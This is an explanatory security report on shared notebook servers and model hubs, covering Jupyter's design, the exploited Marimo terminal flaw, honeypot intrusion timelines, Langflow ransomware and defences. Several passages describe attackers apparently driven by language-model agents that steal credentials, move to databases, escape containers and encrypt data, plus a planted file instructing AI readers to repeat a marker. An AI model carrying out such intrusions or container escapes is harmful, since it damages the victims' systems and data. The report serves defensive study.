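# Security of shared model development platforms and notebook environments

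## Shared platforms for building models, and what attackers want from them

Machine-learning teams usually start from a model that somebody else has published, work on it together through a browser, and store the result where other systems can load it. Two kinds of shared platform support this. Notebook environments let people write and run code in a web page, on a machine that may be in a distant data centre. Model hubs, such as Hugging Face, are sites where people publish and download models, datasets and small hosted applications. Both run code that other people supply, and that code may be able to reach credentials, private data and expensive hardware. Securing these platforms means keeping attackers out and keeping their code out of anything produced on them.

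In what follows, a component is anything a project takes in from outside: a model, a dataset, a notebook, a package (a bundle of reusable code) or a container image (an application packed together with the software it needs). An infected component is one that somebody has altered or built to run an attacker's code or behave as the attacker wants.

### One model's route through a team

Suppose four people at an insurance company want a model that sorts incoming letters by type of claim. Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much, so one of them downloads a suitable model from Hugging Face. The download is a folder whose largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. Other files hold settings, and some models also come with Python code.

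A software library then loads the folder into memory as a working model, and outside code can run at this point, even if the user only meant to open a data file. Some weight files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. Other models need their publisher's own Python files to work. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), which covers five model-sharing platforms and more than 600 developer discussions, treats this custom code as a separate problem from the file format.

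The team brings in outside code along with the model. When a notebook imports an installed package, the package's code runs with the same permissions as the team's own. When somebody copies a tutorial notebook from the web and runs its cells, they run whatever code its writer put there. The shared machine may also have started from a container image that a stranger built, in which case outside code was running before anyone logged in.

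The team then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on their own examples. They do this in a shared notebook on a machine with graphics processors (GPUs). The same process now holds the downloaded model, several thousand customers' letters, and the key to the cloud storage the letters came from.

When the model sorts well enough, the team saves it to its model registry, a store of model versions that training and production systems load from. A test machine then loads the model, followed by a production server. If the team copied the publisher's Python files along with the weights, that code can run again on each machine with that machine's permissions, and the people who run the production server may never have heard of the publisher. An attacker who can write to the registry does not need the original download, because they can put a different model under the expected name.

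### How a notebook runs code

A notebook is a document that mixes text, code and the code's saved output, and is edited and run in a browser. The most widely used notebook software is Jupyter, an open-source project. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of 387 bugs, divides Jupyter into four parts: the browser, the notebook server, the document and the kernel. The notebook server sends the notebook to the browser and passes code to the kernel, the process that runs the code and keeps its variables in memory. The document is a structured text file made up of cells, some with code and some with prose.

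According to Project Jupyter's *Architecture*, the browser, the file on disk and the kernel can exchange data only through the server. The server loads and saves the file, and it sends the kernel only the cells that a user chooses to run. For a defender, this makes the server the point of access to all the other parts.

When a user starts a kernel, the browser sends the server an ordinary HTTP request, the same kind of request it uses to load a web page. The server reads a small specification file with the kernel's launch details and starts the process. Project Jupyter's *Architecture Diagrams* traces this sequence in ten steps. The browser and server also open a WebSocket, a lasting connection on which either side can send at any time, so that output can appear while the code is still running. When the user runs a cell, the browser sends its text over the WebSocket to the server, which forwards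 it to the kernel through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The kernel reports that it is busy, executes the code, sends back whatever the code prints, replies with a status and reports that it is idle. The server relays all these messages to the browser.

On the inner side, the kernel has five sockets, or connection points. One takes requests to run code, one broadcasts output, and one lets running code ask the user to type something. The fourth carries shutdown and debugging messages, so they don't wait behind a long computation, and the fifth checks that the connection is alive. On the outer side, a single WebSocket carries all the channels, according to Project Jupyter's *WebSocket kernel wire protocols*.

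The messages between server and kernel bear a signature, which Project Jupyter's *Messaging in Jupyter* defines as

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, header + parent header + metadata + content)

where the plus signs mean joining the pieces end to end. HMAC is a checksum that nobody can compute without the key, and the key normally sits in a connection file that both sides can read. Another program on the same machine may be able to reach the kernel's port, but without that file it cannot forge a command. An operator can switch the check off by leaving the key empty.

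The server signs commands on behalf of anyone who has logged in, so a command sent through it reaches the kernel with a valid signature whoever typed it. The signature therefore protects the kernel from commands that bypass the server, but access through the server depends entirely on the login. The signature also does not encrypt the message or show whether the code is harmful.

One kernel can also serve several browsers at once, and everyone connected shares the same variables. This suits a team that works together, but it means that a cloud key one person loads into a variable is available to all the others.

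Users of a Jupyter server can also run programs outside notebook cells. Milligan (2018), in *Jupyter as Common Technology Platform for Interactive HPC Services*, described a server at a Minnesota supercomputing centre that offered notebooks, a file browser and a terminal, which is a window for typing commands directly to the operating system. Through these, users could reach any file and run any program that their accounts allowed. Project Jupyter's *Security in the Jupyter Server* therefore states that permission to connect to a kernel or a terminal "should usually be considered equivalent to having all other permissions". The server has an access-control layer that could let one colleague read files and another run code, but it is off by default, so every logged-in user may do everything.

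By default, a notebook server requires an access token to log in. An access token is a secret string that lets anyone who has it act as a user or service. The server generates the token at start-up and prints it as part of a web address, so a person who pastes that address into a chat gives anyone who can read the chat access to the account. An operator can set a password instead or disable both, but Project Jupyter advises against disabling both unless some other layer controls access.

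Remote code execution is the ability to run one's own commands on somebody else's machine over a network. In most software it counts as about the worst thing a flaw can allow, but a notebook server provides it on purpose. The security flaw arises when the wrong people get that ability. Sometimes a stranger reaches the server directly, and sometimes the attack goes through a legitimate user's browser. Attacks through the browser often use cross-site scripting, which makes a trusted web page run an attacker's script in another user's browser. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) gives an example in JupyterLab, the newer Jupyter interface, where merely opening a crafted notebook could run such a script. The flaw's CVE, the public identifier of a known software vulnerability, is CVE-2024-43805.

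### What a multi-user hub adds

Milligan explains that an unmodified notebook server is designed for a local user. It accepts connections only from the machine it runs on and gives its user no permissions beyond those the user already has. Institutions that want people to reach a cluster from their own laptops need more than this, and usually use JupyterHub (unrelated to model hubs), which gives each user a separate notebook server and a way to reach it.

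Project Jupyter's *JupyterHub* describes the platform's components. When someone on the insurance team logs in, their browser connects to a proxy, which passes the request to the hub. A module called the authenticator checks the name and password, often against the company's existing sign-on system. A second module, the spawner, starts a notebook server for that person and leaves a token in the server's environment so that the server can report back to the hub. The hub then gives the proxy a route to the new server, and the person's traffic goes through the proxy without passing through the hub.

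Tenant isolation, the separation of one customer's or user's code and data from another's on shared machines, depends mostly on the spawner in this arrangement, which starts each user's server. JupyterHub's default spawner runs all the servers on the same machine, each under its user's own account. To do that, the hub must run as root, the account with unlimited rights. Other spawners put each server in a container or submit it as a job on a cluster. Project Jupyter warns that a badly configured spawner can let any user read any other user's files.

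By default, a kernel runs with the same data, permissions and user identity as the notebook server that started it, so code in a cell can generally reach whatever the server can, probably including the hub token. An attacker who has taken over one user's kernel will use this access to look for a way to reach other users' servers or the hub. Using access to one machine to reach others is called lateral movement, although on a multi-user hub the servers and the hub may all run on the same physical computer.

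### What a model hub hosts and runs

The model hub Hugging Face hosts over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million applications, called Spaces, according to its *Hub documentation*. It stores models and datasets in Git repositories, which are folders with a complete history of changes. The site also stores container images and offers organisations private repositories where administrators set permissions. Users and their programs can identify themselves with access tokens. Anyone holding a token with write access can publish a new version in the owner's name.

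But much of a hub's work is computation on files that strangers upload. For example, visitors can browse a dataset on Hugging Face without downloading it because the company has prepared the view in advance. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes the process, in which jobs wait in a queue until machines called workers run them. One type of job works out how the dataset divides into parts, and another extracts the first 100 rows of each part. A third downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet, a compact table format, and publishes the converted files on the hub. The company's own machines therefore open files from anyone with an account and send the results back to the public site.

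Hugging Face Spaces go further by running programs that users upload. Users can deploy any application written in Python or packaged in a Docker container, and Hugging Face provides a data-centre GPU if the application needs one. A model hub that runs these programs has the same problem as a multi-user notebook system, but with far more users, who are also more anonymous.

### Why attackers come

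Project Jupyter writes, "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution", and adds that it does not want to limit what a notebook can do. Defenders therefore lose a useful warning sign. An unfamiliar program starting on a payroll server is a reason to investigate, but on a notebook server it is routine, and an attacker's commands look much like an analyst's.

The platforms also hold assets that attackers want. Trained weights can be copied in far less time than it took to train them, and the training data may be confidential. Attackers can make money from GPU time without finding a buyer, by mining cryptocurrency. They can also steal cloud keys. A kernel that reads training data from cloud storage needs a key, which must be stored in a variable, file or setting that code in that kernel can read. If the key has broad permissions, it gives access to much more than the training data.

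Security teams are not always aware of these systems either. Staff at the San Diego Supercomputer Center write in *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) that, from the standpoint of the centre's own policies, a notebook is "a backdoor into the user's account". *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Ramsingh and Verma that the people concerned had poor awareness of threats and too little technical expertise. Convenience can also weaken security. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* records a code change that silenced encryption warnings for single-user servers, which is reasonable on a laptop but unwise on a server that the public can reach. This evidence concerns habits and does not measure the share of notebook servers deployed without a security review, though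 it makes a large share easy to believe.

Finally, attackers can reach more people through a shared platform. Breaking into one notebook server exposes one team or institution, whereas a compromised popular component goes to everyone who downloads it until somebody notices. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025.

### Theft and infection

Attackers can steal or misuse what the platform holds, for example by copying model weights, taking keys, locking files or mining cryptocurrency on its GPUs. They can also alter a model, package or notebook before it leaves the platform, so that its users receive the changes.

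Theft and infection call for different responses. After a theft, the victim is whoever kept things on the platform, and the familiar, if painful, remedies are to revoke the keys, rebuild the machine, and tell the customers whose data was on it. After an infection, the victims may be people the platform's operator has never dealt with. Cleaning the server doesn't fix infected copies that have already left it, so someone has to find out which registry entries and production systems took them in. An infection can also leave the platform working normally, with no missing files and no unusual bill for computing time.

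Credential theft and model tampering often lead to each other. A thief who finds a publishing token in a notebook can use it to replace a model on a hub. When another team loads the replacement, code in it can search that team's machine for keys. A defender who finds either harm therefore has a reason to look for the other.

### Cao's map of the threats

*Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), by Phuong Cao of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, was an early attempt to classify attacks on notebooks. It distinguishes ransomware (locking up files and demanding payment), data exfiltration (copying data out), security misconfiguration, and the abuse of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. All four were long familiar in supercomputing, but Cao claims they have since evolved to target Jupyter in particular. The taxonomy lists the terminal, the file browser and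 cells of unknown origin as the attack surface. Cao expects the laboratories that run the machines to face irreproducible results, legal action, and loss of reputation and funding.

Three of the classes are things an attacker does, while misconfiguration is a way to gain access. A notebook server without a password may end up mining cryptocurrency, losing its data, or both, so one incident can belong to two classes. This is a minor flaw in a first classification, but anyone counting incidents by class would first have to decide how to handle the overlap.

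Cao presented the workshop paper in Atlanta in November 2024, alongside that year's Supercomputing conference. Cao surveyed publicly documented threats, drew on conversations in the research-computing community, and reproduced one attack that relied on a notebook's access token. The paper gives no figures for how often each kind of attack happens or what it costs, and Cao calls the list of attacks "incomplete and preliminary". The 2025 literature review nonetheless describes the analysis as "exhaustive". The paper's other proposals concern auditing and include honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to record what attackers do.

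Cao wrote the taxonomy for supercomputing centres, where the valuable assets are data, models and machine time, so it deals almost entirely with theft and misuse. Cao mentions infection only once, remarking that login modules from third-party developers "may even contain supply chain malware attacks", meaning malicious code that arrives inside a component.

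## Notebook servers that accept commands from strangers

By default, a Jupyter server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on and requires a token. Strangers get in when somebody has changed those settings, or when the software allows access that the settings don't control.

People have ordinary reasons to change a notebook server's default settings. Any program that accepts network connections must choose which of the machine's addresses to accept them on, which is called binding. A server bound to the loopback address accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. This works for a notebook on the user's own laptop, but someone whose notebook runs on a rented cloud machine can't reach it from their desk, so they bind the server to all the machine's addresses, including any public one. People who run notebooks in containers have reason to make the same change, because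 each container has its own loopback address that nothing outside the container can reach.

The token still protects the server. But by default it changes with every restart, and someone has to copy it from the start-up messages each time, which is inconvenient for demonstrations and scripts. An operator may therefore disable the token and rely on a firewall to keep outsiders away. If the firewall rule is missing, anyone who finds the server's address gets a working notebook and probably a terminal.

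A token gives little protection if other people can read it. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks*, a paper from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, describes users who started notebooks from the command line, which by default sent everything over unencrypted HTTP, and who took little care to protect the notebook's address. An eavesdropper on the network could copy both the address and the password.

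Attackers were using open Jupyter servers for ransomware by 2022. That year, Aqua Security, which sells security software for cloud systems, put a decoy Jupyter server online with authentication switched off and with notebooks and data files on it. According to the company's *Threat Alert*, an intruder opened the server, downloaded some tools and pasted in a Python script that encrypts every file under a chosen folder and then deletes itself. The attack stopped early and no ransom note appeared. Aqua suspected that the intruder was experimenting or that the decoy had timed out, and ran the script in its own lab to see how the rest of the attack would work.

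Aqua Security also searched Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and found about 200 Jupyter servers with no authentication, some of which were probably other people's decoys. That count is four years old and covers only Jupyter, so it doesn't show how many notebook servers are open today. In October 2023 another security company, Cado Security, described a campaign it named Qubitstrike, whose operators used open Jupyter servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal cloud credentials.

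### Marimo's unguarded terminal

In those cases, the owner could have kept the attacker out by leaving the login on, but owners of Marimo servers had no such protection in April 2026.

Marimo is an open-source Python notebook, newer and much less widely used than Jupyter. Like Jupyter, it offers a terminal, and the browser connects to the notebook and the terminal through separate server addresses, called endpoints. The server checked that the user had logged in when a browser opened a WebSocket to the notebook endpoint, but not when it opened one to the terminal endpoint. There it checked only which mode Marimo was running in and whether the platform supported a terminal, then started a command session with all the rights of the Marimo process. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore open a terminal, even if the operator had set a strong password.

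This flaw is CVE-2026-39987. GCVE's *marimo Affected by Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* (2026) rates its severity 9.3 or 9.8 out of 10, depending on the scoring system's version, and classes it as missing authentication for a critical function. An attacker needs no account and no action by a legitimate user.

Accounts differ on which versions have the flaw. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) lists 0.20.4 and earlier, while GCVE lists everything before 0.23.0, which fixed the flaw. Users of the several releases in between should treat them as vulnerable, since updating takes little effort and Sysdig itself recommends 0.23.0 or later.

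### The first week of attacks

Most public information about attacks on Marimo comes from Sysdig, which sells software that monitors running cloud systems for signs of intrusion. Within hours of the advisory, its researchers set up vulnerable Marimo servers as honeypots with several cloud providers.

GitHub published the advisory at 21:50 UTC on 8 April 2026. The first attack on one of Sysdig's decoys came at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes later. Sysdig found no public exploit code at that time, but the attacker hardly needed any, since the advisory disclosed the endpoint's path and its missing login check. The interval is an upper limit on how long real servers were safe, because Sysdig would not have seen an earlier attack on one.

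The attacker first ran a short script to confirm that commands worked, and disconnected after nine seconds. Two minutes later they came back and looked around by hand. In a third session, from 07:43 to 07:45, they opened a settings file in which Sysdig had placed realistic but fake cloud keys, tried to read every other file in the folder and searched for SSH keys, which people use to log in to remote machines. Sysdig's figure of "under 3 minutes" covers only this session, and the theft took about 13 minutes from first contact. The attacker returned more than an hour later, read the same file again and checked the command history, perhaps to see whether anyone else had been there, but never installed anything.

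In the first 12 hours, another 125 addresses scanned the decoys or sent them web requests, but none used the flaw. Sysdig concludes from the speed of the attack that attackers watch advisories for obscure software as well as well-known products, and the case supports that. Sysdig also suggests that attackers use AI to turn advisories into exploits. The evidence for this is weak, because Sysdig judged the intruder's exploration to be manual and the exploit needed only one unauthenticated connection.

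Attackers' interest grew quickly, and Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, counted 662 exploit events on the decoys from 11 to 14 April. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) attributes them to 11 addresses in its text and 12 in its timeline. Its list of sources has 12 entries, but one covers a range of addresses. The number of events doesn't show how many attackers there were either, since a single address in Germany produced 195 of them in a little over three hours.

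Whoever was using that address tried more than 15 ways to make the decoy open a connection back to their machine. When these failed, they took the address and password of a PostgreSQL database from the notebook's environment and logged in to it. The database was also a decoy. They ran nine queries in five minutes to see what it contained. Another intruder, working from Hong Kong, took a password from the settings file and copied the contents of a Redis server, a store that applications use for temporary data such as login sessions. Of the ten other sources on Clark's list, two looked for credentials and two tried to install malware. The rest browsed the files or only checked that the flaw worked.

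On 12 April, one intruder used the Marimo terminal to download malware from a Hugging Face Space. The Space's name imitated that of VS Code, a popular code editor, and the malware shared its name with a legitimate tool for managing AI agents. It was a new variant of NKAbuse, a program that gives an attacker lasting remote control and receives commands through a public peer-to-peer network. The installer set the malware to restart after a reboot.

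The Space held no model and only hosted files for download. Clark points out that model scanners would have had nothing to inspect. Blocking by reputation would also have failed, since none of the 16 services Clark consulted rated the domain as malicious. A company whose data scientists download models every day can't easily block the whole site.

The decoys show what people who attack Marimo look for once inside. Clark concludes from these attacks that criminals now prefer AI systems as a way in, but the decoys can't establish this because they all ran Marimo and so recorded only attacks on it. Sekoia, another security vendor, saw intruders behave similarly on a decoy running Flowise, a tool for building applications on language models. Sekoia reports that one intruder stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

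### From a notebook to a database on 10 May 2026

A month after the advisory, Sysdig recorded an intrusion that went through four systems. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the Marimo terminal |
| 18:24:14 | The attacker starts searching for credentials |
| 19:26:31 | First call to Amazon's cloud, AWS, with a stolen key |
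| 19:26:52 | First request for a stored SSH key |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the bastion |
| 19:32:23 | Final database query |

The attacker first searched settings files, the environment of running processes and the standard file for AWS credentials, where secrets are often stored on a notebook server, and found two cloud credentials. The attacker used one of them to look up the key's owner in AWS, then to list the contents of Secrets Manager, a service in which companies store passwords and keys. One entry was an SSH private key. The attacker requested it 12 times in 22 seconds through 11 Cloudflare addresses, which defeats alarms that count calls from a single address.

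The attacker used the SSH key to log in to a bastion, a gateway machine through which administrators enter a private network. A file there contained a database password, which the attacker used to list the tables of an internal PostgreSQL database and copy out six of them. The work on the bastion took eight sessions and 113 seconds.

Only the first step depended on a software flaw. After that, the attacker used valid credentials for their normal purpose, and each system stored a credential for the next. If the notebook's cloud key had been restricted so that it could not read the SSH key, the attack would have stopped there, even with Marimo unpatched.

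The timeline runs about 69 minutes from the first connection to the final query, which doesn't quite fit the "under one hour" that Sysdig's summary gives for the whole attack. Clark also places the first AWS call 48 minutes after the Marimo session ended, and elsewhere describes a four-minute gap between the search for credentials and that call, although the timeline has more than an hour between the start of the search and the call. These discrepancies don't change the sequence of events, but they make the one-hour figure too unreliable to quote as a measurement.

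### Did a language model run the attack?

Clark argues that an agent, a language model that issues commands and reads the results before choosing the next one, ran everything after the initial break-in. The use of automation is undisputed, but Clark also claims that software composed the commands during the attack. There are four arguments for this claim.

Nothing on the bastion identified the application that owned the database, yet the attacker went straight for a table called "credential". The other table names fit Langflow, a framework for building applications on language models, but no Langflow release has a table called "credential". Clark interprets this as a model guessing from general knowledge. But the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds earlier, and wouldn't have needed to guess if "credential" was on it. Clark doesn't report what the list contained.

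Clark also found a stray comment in Chinese among the commands, meaning "See what else we can do". There is little reason to put such a remark in a prepared script. Clark concedes that a person might type it, but not while sending commands through six addresses at that pace. The addresses add little to the argument, because Clark also reports that the attacker used a service that changes the address from one request to the next, and it would do so whoever had written the commands.

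The form of the commands is better evidence. They put separators between results, cut long output to 30 or 40 lines and discarded error messages. A person reading a screen doesn't need the separators, and a script that saves everything to disk doesn't need to shorten the output. Both would help a language model, which can process only a limited amount of text at a time. Clark admits that careful programmers do each of these things, and bases the argument on their appearing together.

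Finally, the attacker kept using what they had just found. They took the database password from a file they had read moments before, and picked the SSH key from a list of secrets they had requested 20 seconds earlier. Clark accepts that a script could do this too, if somebody wrote enough code to interpret the results.

In September, Sysdig reported that an intruder had used the same flaw and gone from the notebook to a bastion in eight seconds (Infosecurity Magazine, *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*). Sysdig found no sign of a language model. The intruder had spent about four hours writing and correcting Python scripts, stored eight of them on the server, and then run the finished sequence with one command. An attack's speed therefore can't show whether a model or a well-prepared person carried it out.

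By then Sysdig had a better test. It had planted a file in the vulnerable container that told any language model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, every attacker that Sysdig had classed as AI-driven in its work on this flaw repeated the marker, while the person with the scripts looked at the file twice and did not. Repeating the marker is strong evidence that an attacker is a model, because a person has no reason to copy it out. But a model may ignore the instruction, so failing to repeat the marker is weaker evidence that the attacker is human.

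Clark mentioned no marker in May. If the May intruder did repeat one, Sysdig has better evidence than it published at the time. An agent is the most likely explanation for the published evidence, mainly because of the comment and the form of the commands, but this is one vendor's reading of its own recordings. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as *Incident 1670* with the word "reportedly" and credits the attribution to Sysdig, so the entry doesn't confirm it independently. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) attributes another Marimo intrusion, on 29 May, to an agent that also broke out of its container.

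The May target was probably a decoy, though Clark never states whether it was one or belonged to a customer. Sysdig had been running vulnerable Marimo servers with fake keys since April, it had recordings of the commands on both the notebook and the bastion, and the report names no victim and describes no clean-up. In that case, the "internal database" held nothing of value, and Sysdig had planted the keys that led to it. The recordings would still be good evidence of what an attacker does with such keys, but not of how many companies leave keys exposed in this way.

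### The same fault in Langflow and Ray

Langflow has had the same kind of fault, though it isn't a notebook. Until version 1.3.0, anyone could run Python on a Langflow server without logging in, through an endpoint meant to check whether a user's code is valid. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its catalogue of exploited flaws in May 2025. According to Sysdig, attackers targeted a different Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, within 20 hours of its disclosure, again before any public exploit code existed.

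Ray is a framework that spreads computing work over many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs ran them without requiring a login. Ray's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022), because they meant Ray to run only inside a controlled network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were taking over Ray systems whose owners had put them on the internet anyway.

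An attacker whom Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER got in through the older Langflow flaw. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes how the attacker searched a Langflow server for credentials and then, from there, attacked a separate database server that held the settings for a company's applications. The attacker encrypted the settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. The attacker's code printed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so paying would probably not have brought the data back.

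Clark describes the database server as a real production system. The Langflow server looks like a decoy, since Clark writes of files captured "inside the jail" and of text planted for the attacker to read. Sysdig therefore saw the damage only through code that passed through its own machine. The figure of 1,342 encrypted settings comes from the attacker's ransom note. The attacker also claimed, in a code comment, to have copied the data before deleting it, but Sysdig could not verify this.

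Clark calls this the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. The evidence that a model was running the attack is stronger than in the May case. The code contained long explanations of why each target was worth attacking. When a newly created account failed to log in, the attacker correctly fixed the problem within 31 seconds. The attacker also acted on planted text in a way that required understanding it. It is less clear that the model ran the whole operation, because the attacker already had an administrator's password when they reached the database, and Sysdig never saw them obtain it. A person may have chosen the target and supplied the password.

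### Ransomware aimed at model files

The same attacker returned to the same Langflow server later in July 2026 with a program that encrypts files. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, calls it ENCFORGE and lists about 180 file types that it looks for. They include most of the common formats for model weights, along with training datasets and the indexes that applications use to search documents by meaning. The program's help text explains how to add more types, and its example is a format for fine-tuned additions to a model, which strongly suggests that the model formats were included on purpose.

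The attack went badly. The attacker tried to download ENCFORGE to the server, but the file never arrived. Sysdig later found it on the attacker's machine under a name that began with a dot. The attacker had requested it without the dot, which may be the only reason the download failed. The attacker then spent about five and a half minutes writing scripts to break out of the container. The scripts used the control connection of Docker, the software that runs the containers, and access to that connection amounts to full control of the host. The last script was meant to copy ENCFORGE to the host and start it. Clark doesn't report that ENCFORGE encrypted any models. The server was probably a decoy, since it stayed vulnerable and accessible to the same attacker after an earlier break-in.

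Ransomware for model files exists, but there is no evidence in this case that anyone lost a model to it. Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned production model costs $75,000 to $500,000, counting several training runs and the engineers' time. Sysdig gives no worked example for its estimate, and actual costs would vary greatly with the model.

A team with a clean copy of an encrypted model can restore it, so Clark's claim that such models cannot be restored goes too far. Clark advises keeping copies offline or in storage that nobody can alter, which limits the loss to work done since the last copy. The danger is greatest when the weights, the training data and the only backup are on one machine, because a team without a copy of the data elsewhere must reassemble it before it can train anything.

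ENCFORGE contains no code for sending files out, so the attacker could not use it to steal files and threaten to publish them. In the 2022 attack on Aqua's decoy server, the attacker manually pasted in a script that encrypted the files in a folder. ENCFORGE is a more serious tool, but both attacks required a server that ran code from strangers.

### What keeps strangers out

The simplest defence is to leave the default token on and bind the server to the loopback address. A working login would have kept Aqua's intruder out. A token doesn't help if somebody else obtains it, or if an endpoint doesn't check it. In April, Marimo users who had set a password were still exposed through an endpoint that didn't require it.

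Sysdig therefore recommends a firewall or an authenticating proxy, which is a separate program that receives all traffic and requires a login before passing anything on. Such a proxy would have protected Marimo's terminal despite the flaw, provided that it covered every endpoint, including WebSocket connections, and that nobody could bypass it and reach the server directly.

The San Diego centre's Satellite service is a proxy meant to make secure notebooks easy to run for users who won't configure security themselves. The centre had recommended two safer ways to run a notebook. Users could create an encryption certificate by hand, but browsers don't trust a certificate unless a recognised authority has signed it. They could also send the traffic through an encrypted SSH tunnel, but some firewalls cut the connection after a minute or two of inactivity. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service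 for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* reports that users instead went on doing "the easy insecure thing they've always done".

A user runs one script on the supercomputer. The script requests a token from Satellite and receives a web address made from it, such as three ordinary words followed by the centre's domain. It then queues the notebook as a job to run on one of the supercomputer's compute nodes. Until the job starts, the address shows only a waiting page. When the job starts, it sends the token and the notebook's port number to Satellite, which records the node they came from and links the address to that notebook. The user's browser then has an encrypted connection to Satellite, which forwards the traffic to the node. The link expires after a set time, which can't exceed the system's maximum job length.

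To limit misuse, Satellite accepts token requests only from inside the cluster and links only to machines inside it. Each notebook has its own subdomain, so the browser keeps one notebook's login cookies away from another. The staff also recommend using a domain plainly labelled as user content, because a criminal could otherwise use the service to put a fake login page under the institution's name.

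The paper calls Satellite "token-authenticated", but the token is part of the web address, and the paper describes no separate login for visitors. Anyone who obtains the address can reach the notebook, which is then protected only by its own password. Satellite would have hidden a vulnerable Marimo server from internet scans, but anyone who had seen the link could still have reached it. A proxy that requires each visitor to sign in with a personal account closes that gap.

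Traffic between Satellite and the compute node travels as plain HTTP. The staff consider this acceptable because the same internal network already carries users' home directories unencrypted. That is a reasonable argument that HTTP adds little risk, but an attacker already on the network could still read the traffic. The service has run since autumn 2020, and more than 60 people used it in one summer course, but the paper contains no measurements of its effect on security.

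For people who can't update right away, Sysdig suggests disabling the terminal, which removes the endpoint that Marimo left open. This also takes away a tool that many legitimate users rely on, and it does little to limit a stranger who gets into the notebook itself, because the kernel still runs any code that reaches it and a cell can start most of the programs that a terminal can.

Updating to 0.23.0 fixes the flaw, but few organisations can update everything within ten hours, especially overnight, and many would not have known that they needed to. According to GCVE, the CVE record appeared at 17:16 UTC on 9 April, almost ten hours after the first recorded attack, so a scanner that looks only for CVE numbers would have missed the flaw until then. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 23 April and gave federal agencies until 7 May to deal with it. Research teams also install notebooks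 without telling the security staff, who then don't know to update them.

An update does not protect a server whose owner has switched off the login, or take back what an attacker has already copied. Sysdig advises replacing the cloud keys, database passwords and SSH keys that were on any Marimo server that has been open to the internet.

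## Notebook files that attack the person who opens them

A login and a firewall keep strangers away from a notebook server, but neither inspects the files that legitimate users bring in. A colleague's notebook or a tutorial from the web can contain JavaScript as well as Python, and the browser may run that JavaScript in the user's logged-in session, so the attacker doesn't need to connect to the server.

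### From an opened file to code on the server

When a cell draws a chart or a table, the kernel often returns it as HTML, sometimes with JavaScript that makes it interactive. Jupyter saves this output in the notebook file, and anyone who edits the file can replace it with other HTML. Text cells can also contain HTML because they use Markdown, which allows it.

Browsers limit what a script can do based on its page's origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port in the address. A script running in a Jupyter page has that page's origin, so it can send the server any request that the page can, and the browser attaches the user's login. This lets the script open files, start kernels and open terminals.

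An attacker can write a script into a notebook's saved output and send the file to someone on the insurance company's team. When she opens it in JupyterLab, her browser displays the saved output before she runs any cells. If Jupyter's protections fail, the script runs in her page, finds her access token and sends it to the attacker. The attacker can then use the token to start a terminal or a kernel through the server's REST API, the set of web addresses that programs use to control the server, and run commands with her permissions.

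Those last steps work only if the attacker can reach the server. If the server uses a loopback setting, it accepts connections only from the user's laptop, so an outsider can't use a stolen token. But this setting gives little protection against a hostile file, because the script can send its commands from the user's browser, which can reach the server, without stealing the token.

### Which output Jupyter trusts

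Jupyter's developers want no code to run just because a user has opened someone else's notebook. Jupyter's security documentation reduces this to one question: "Did the current user do this?"

Jupyter trusts output that the user produced, so it displays any HTML and runs any JavaScript in it. In output from anyone else, JavaScript never runs, and a sanitiser removes scripts, code triggered by clicks and other active content from the HTML. Jupyter always sanitises Markdown cells, even in the user's own notebook.

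Jupyter uses signatures to record between sessions whether a notebook's output is trusted. When a user runs and saves a notebook, the server computes a signature from the file's contents and a secret key, and stores it in a database that only that user can write to. When the user next opens the file, the server computes the signature again and looks for a match. If it finds one, the saved output runs in full. If somebody has changed the file since then, the signatures differ and Jupyter treats the output as untrusted.

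During a session, Jupyter tracks whether each output is trusted, but a signature covers the whole file. If any untrusted output remains when the user saves, the server stores no signature, and even the user's own output is untrusted the next time the file is opened. The user can clear the remaining untrusted outputs, re-run their cells, or choose "Trust Notebook" from a menu. The menu command computes and stores a signature without examining the content.

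A signature shows only that the user ran or accepted a notebook, so a signed notebook can still be harmful. Someone who can't see a colleague's interactive chart may choose "Trust Notebook" to display it, and any hostile script in the file then runs too. Re-running the cells of an unfamiliar notebook is no safer, because that runs the notebook's Python code in the kernel. Marimo similarly sanitises what it shows before the first run and trusts the output afterwards.

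Until the user runs or trusts the notebook, safety depends largely on the sanitiser, and sanitisers are hard to get right. Jupyter's documentation names Google Caja as the filter for Markdown. In a mailing-list reply, *Can somebody explain why all html styling in markdown cells has been disabled*, Sailer (2022) explained that the developers had to replace a deprecated library that had a critical vulnerability, and that the new one initially removed harmless styling as well. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Jupyterlab package* lists a different failure, a 2024 flaw that let an attacker act as any user who previewed a malicious Markdown file.

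### Buttons that run commands

A Markdown document in JupyterLab can contain a button that runs one of the program's own commands. The example in the documentation opens the "About" window, but other commands run code or delete files.

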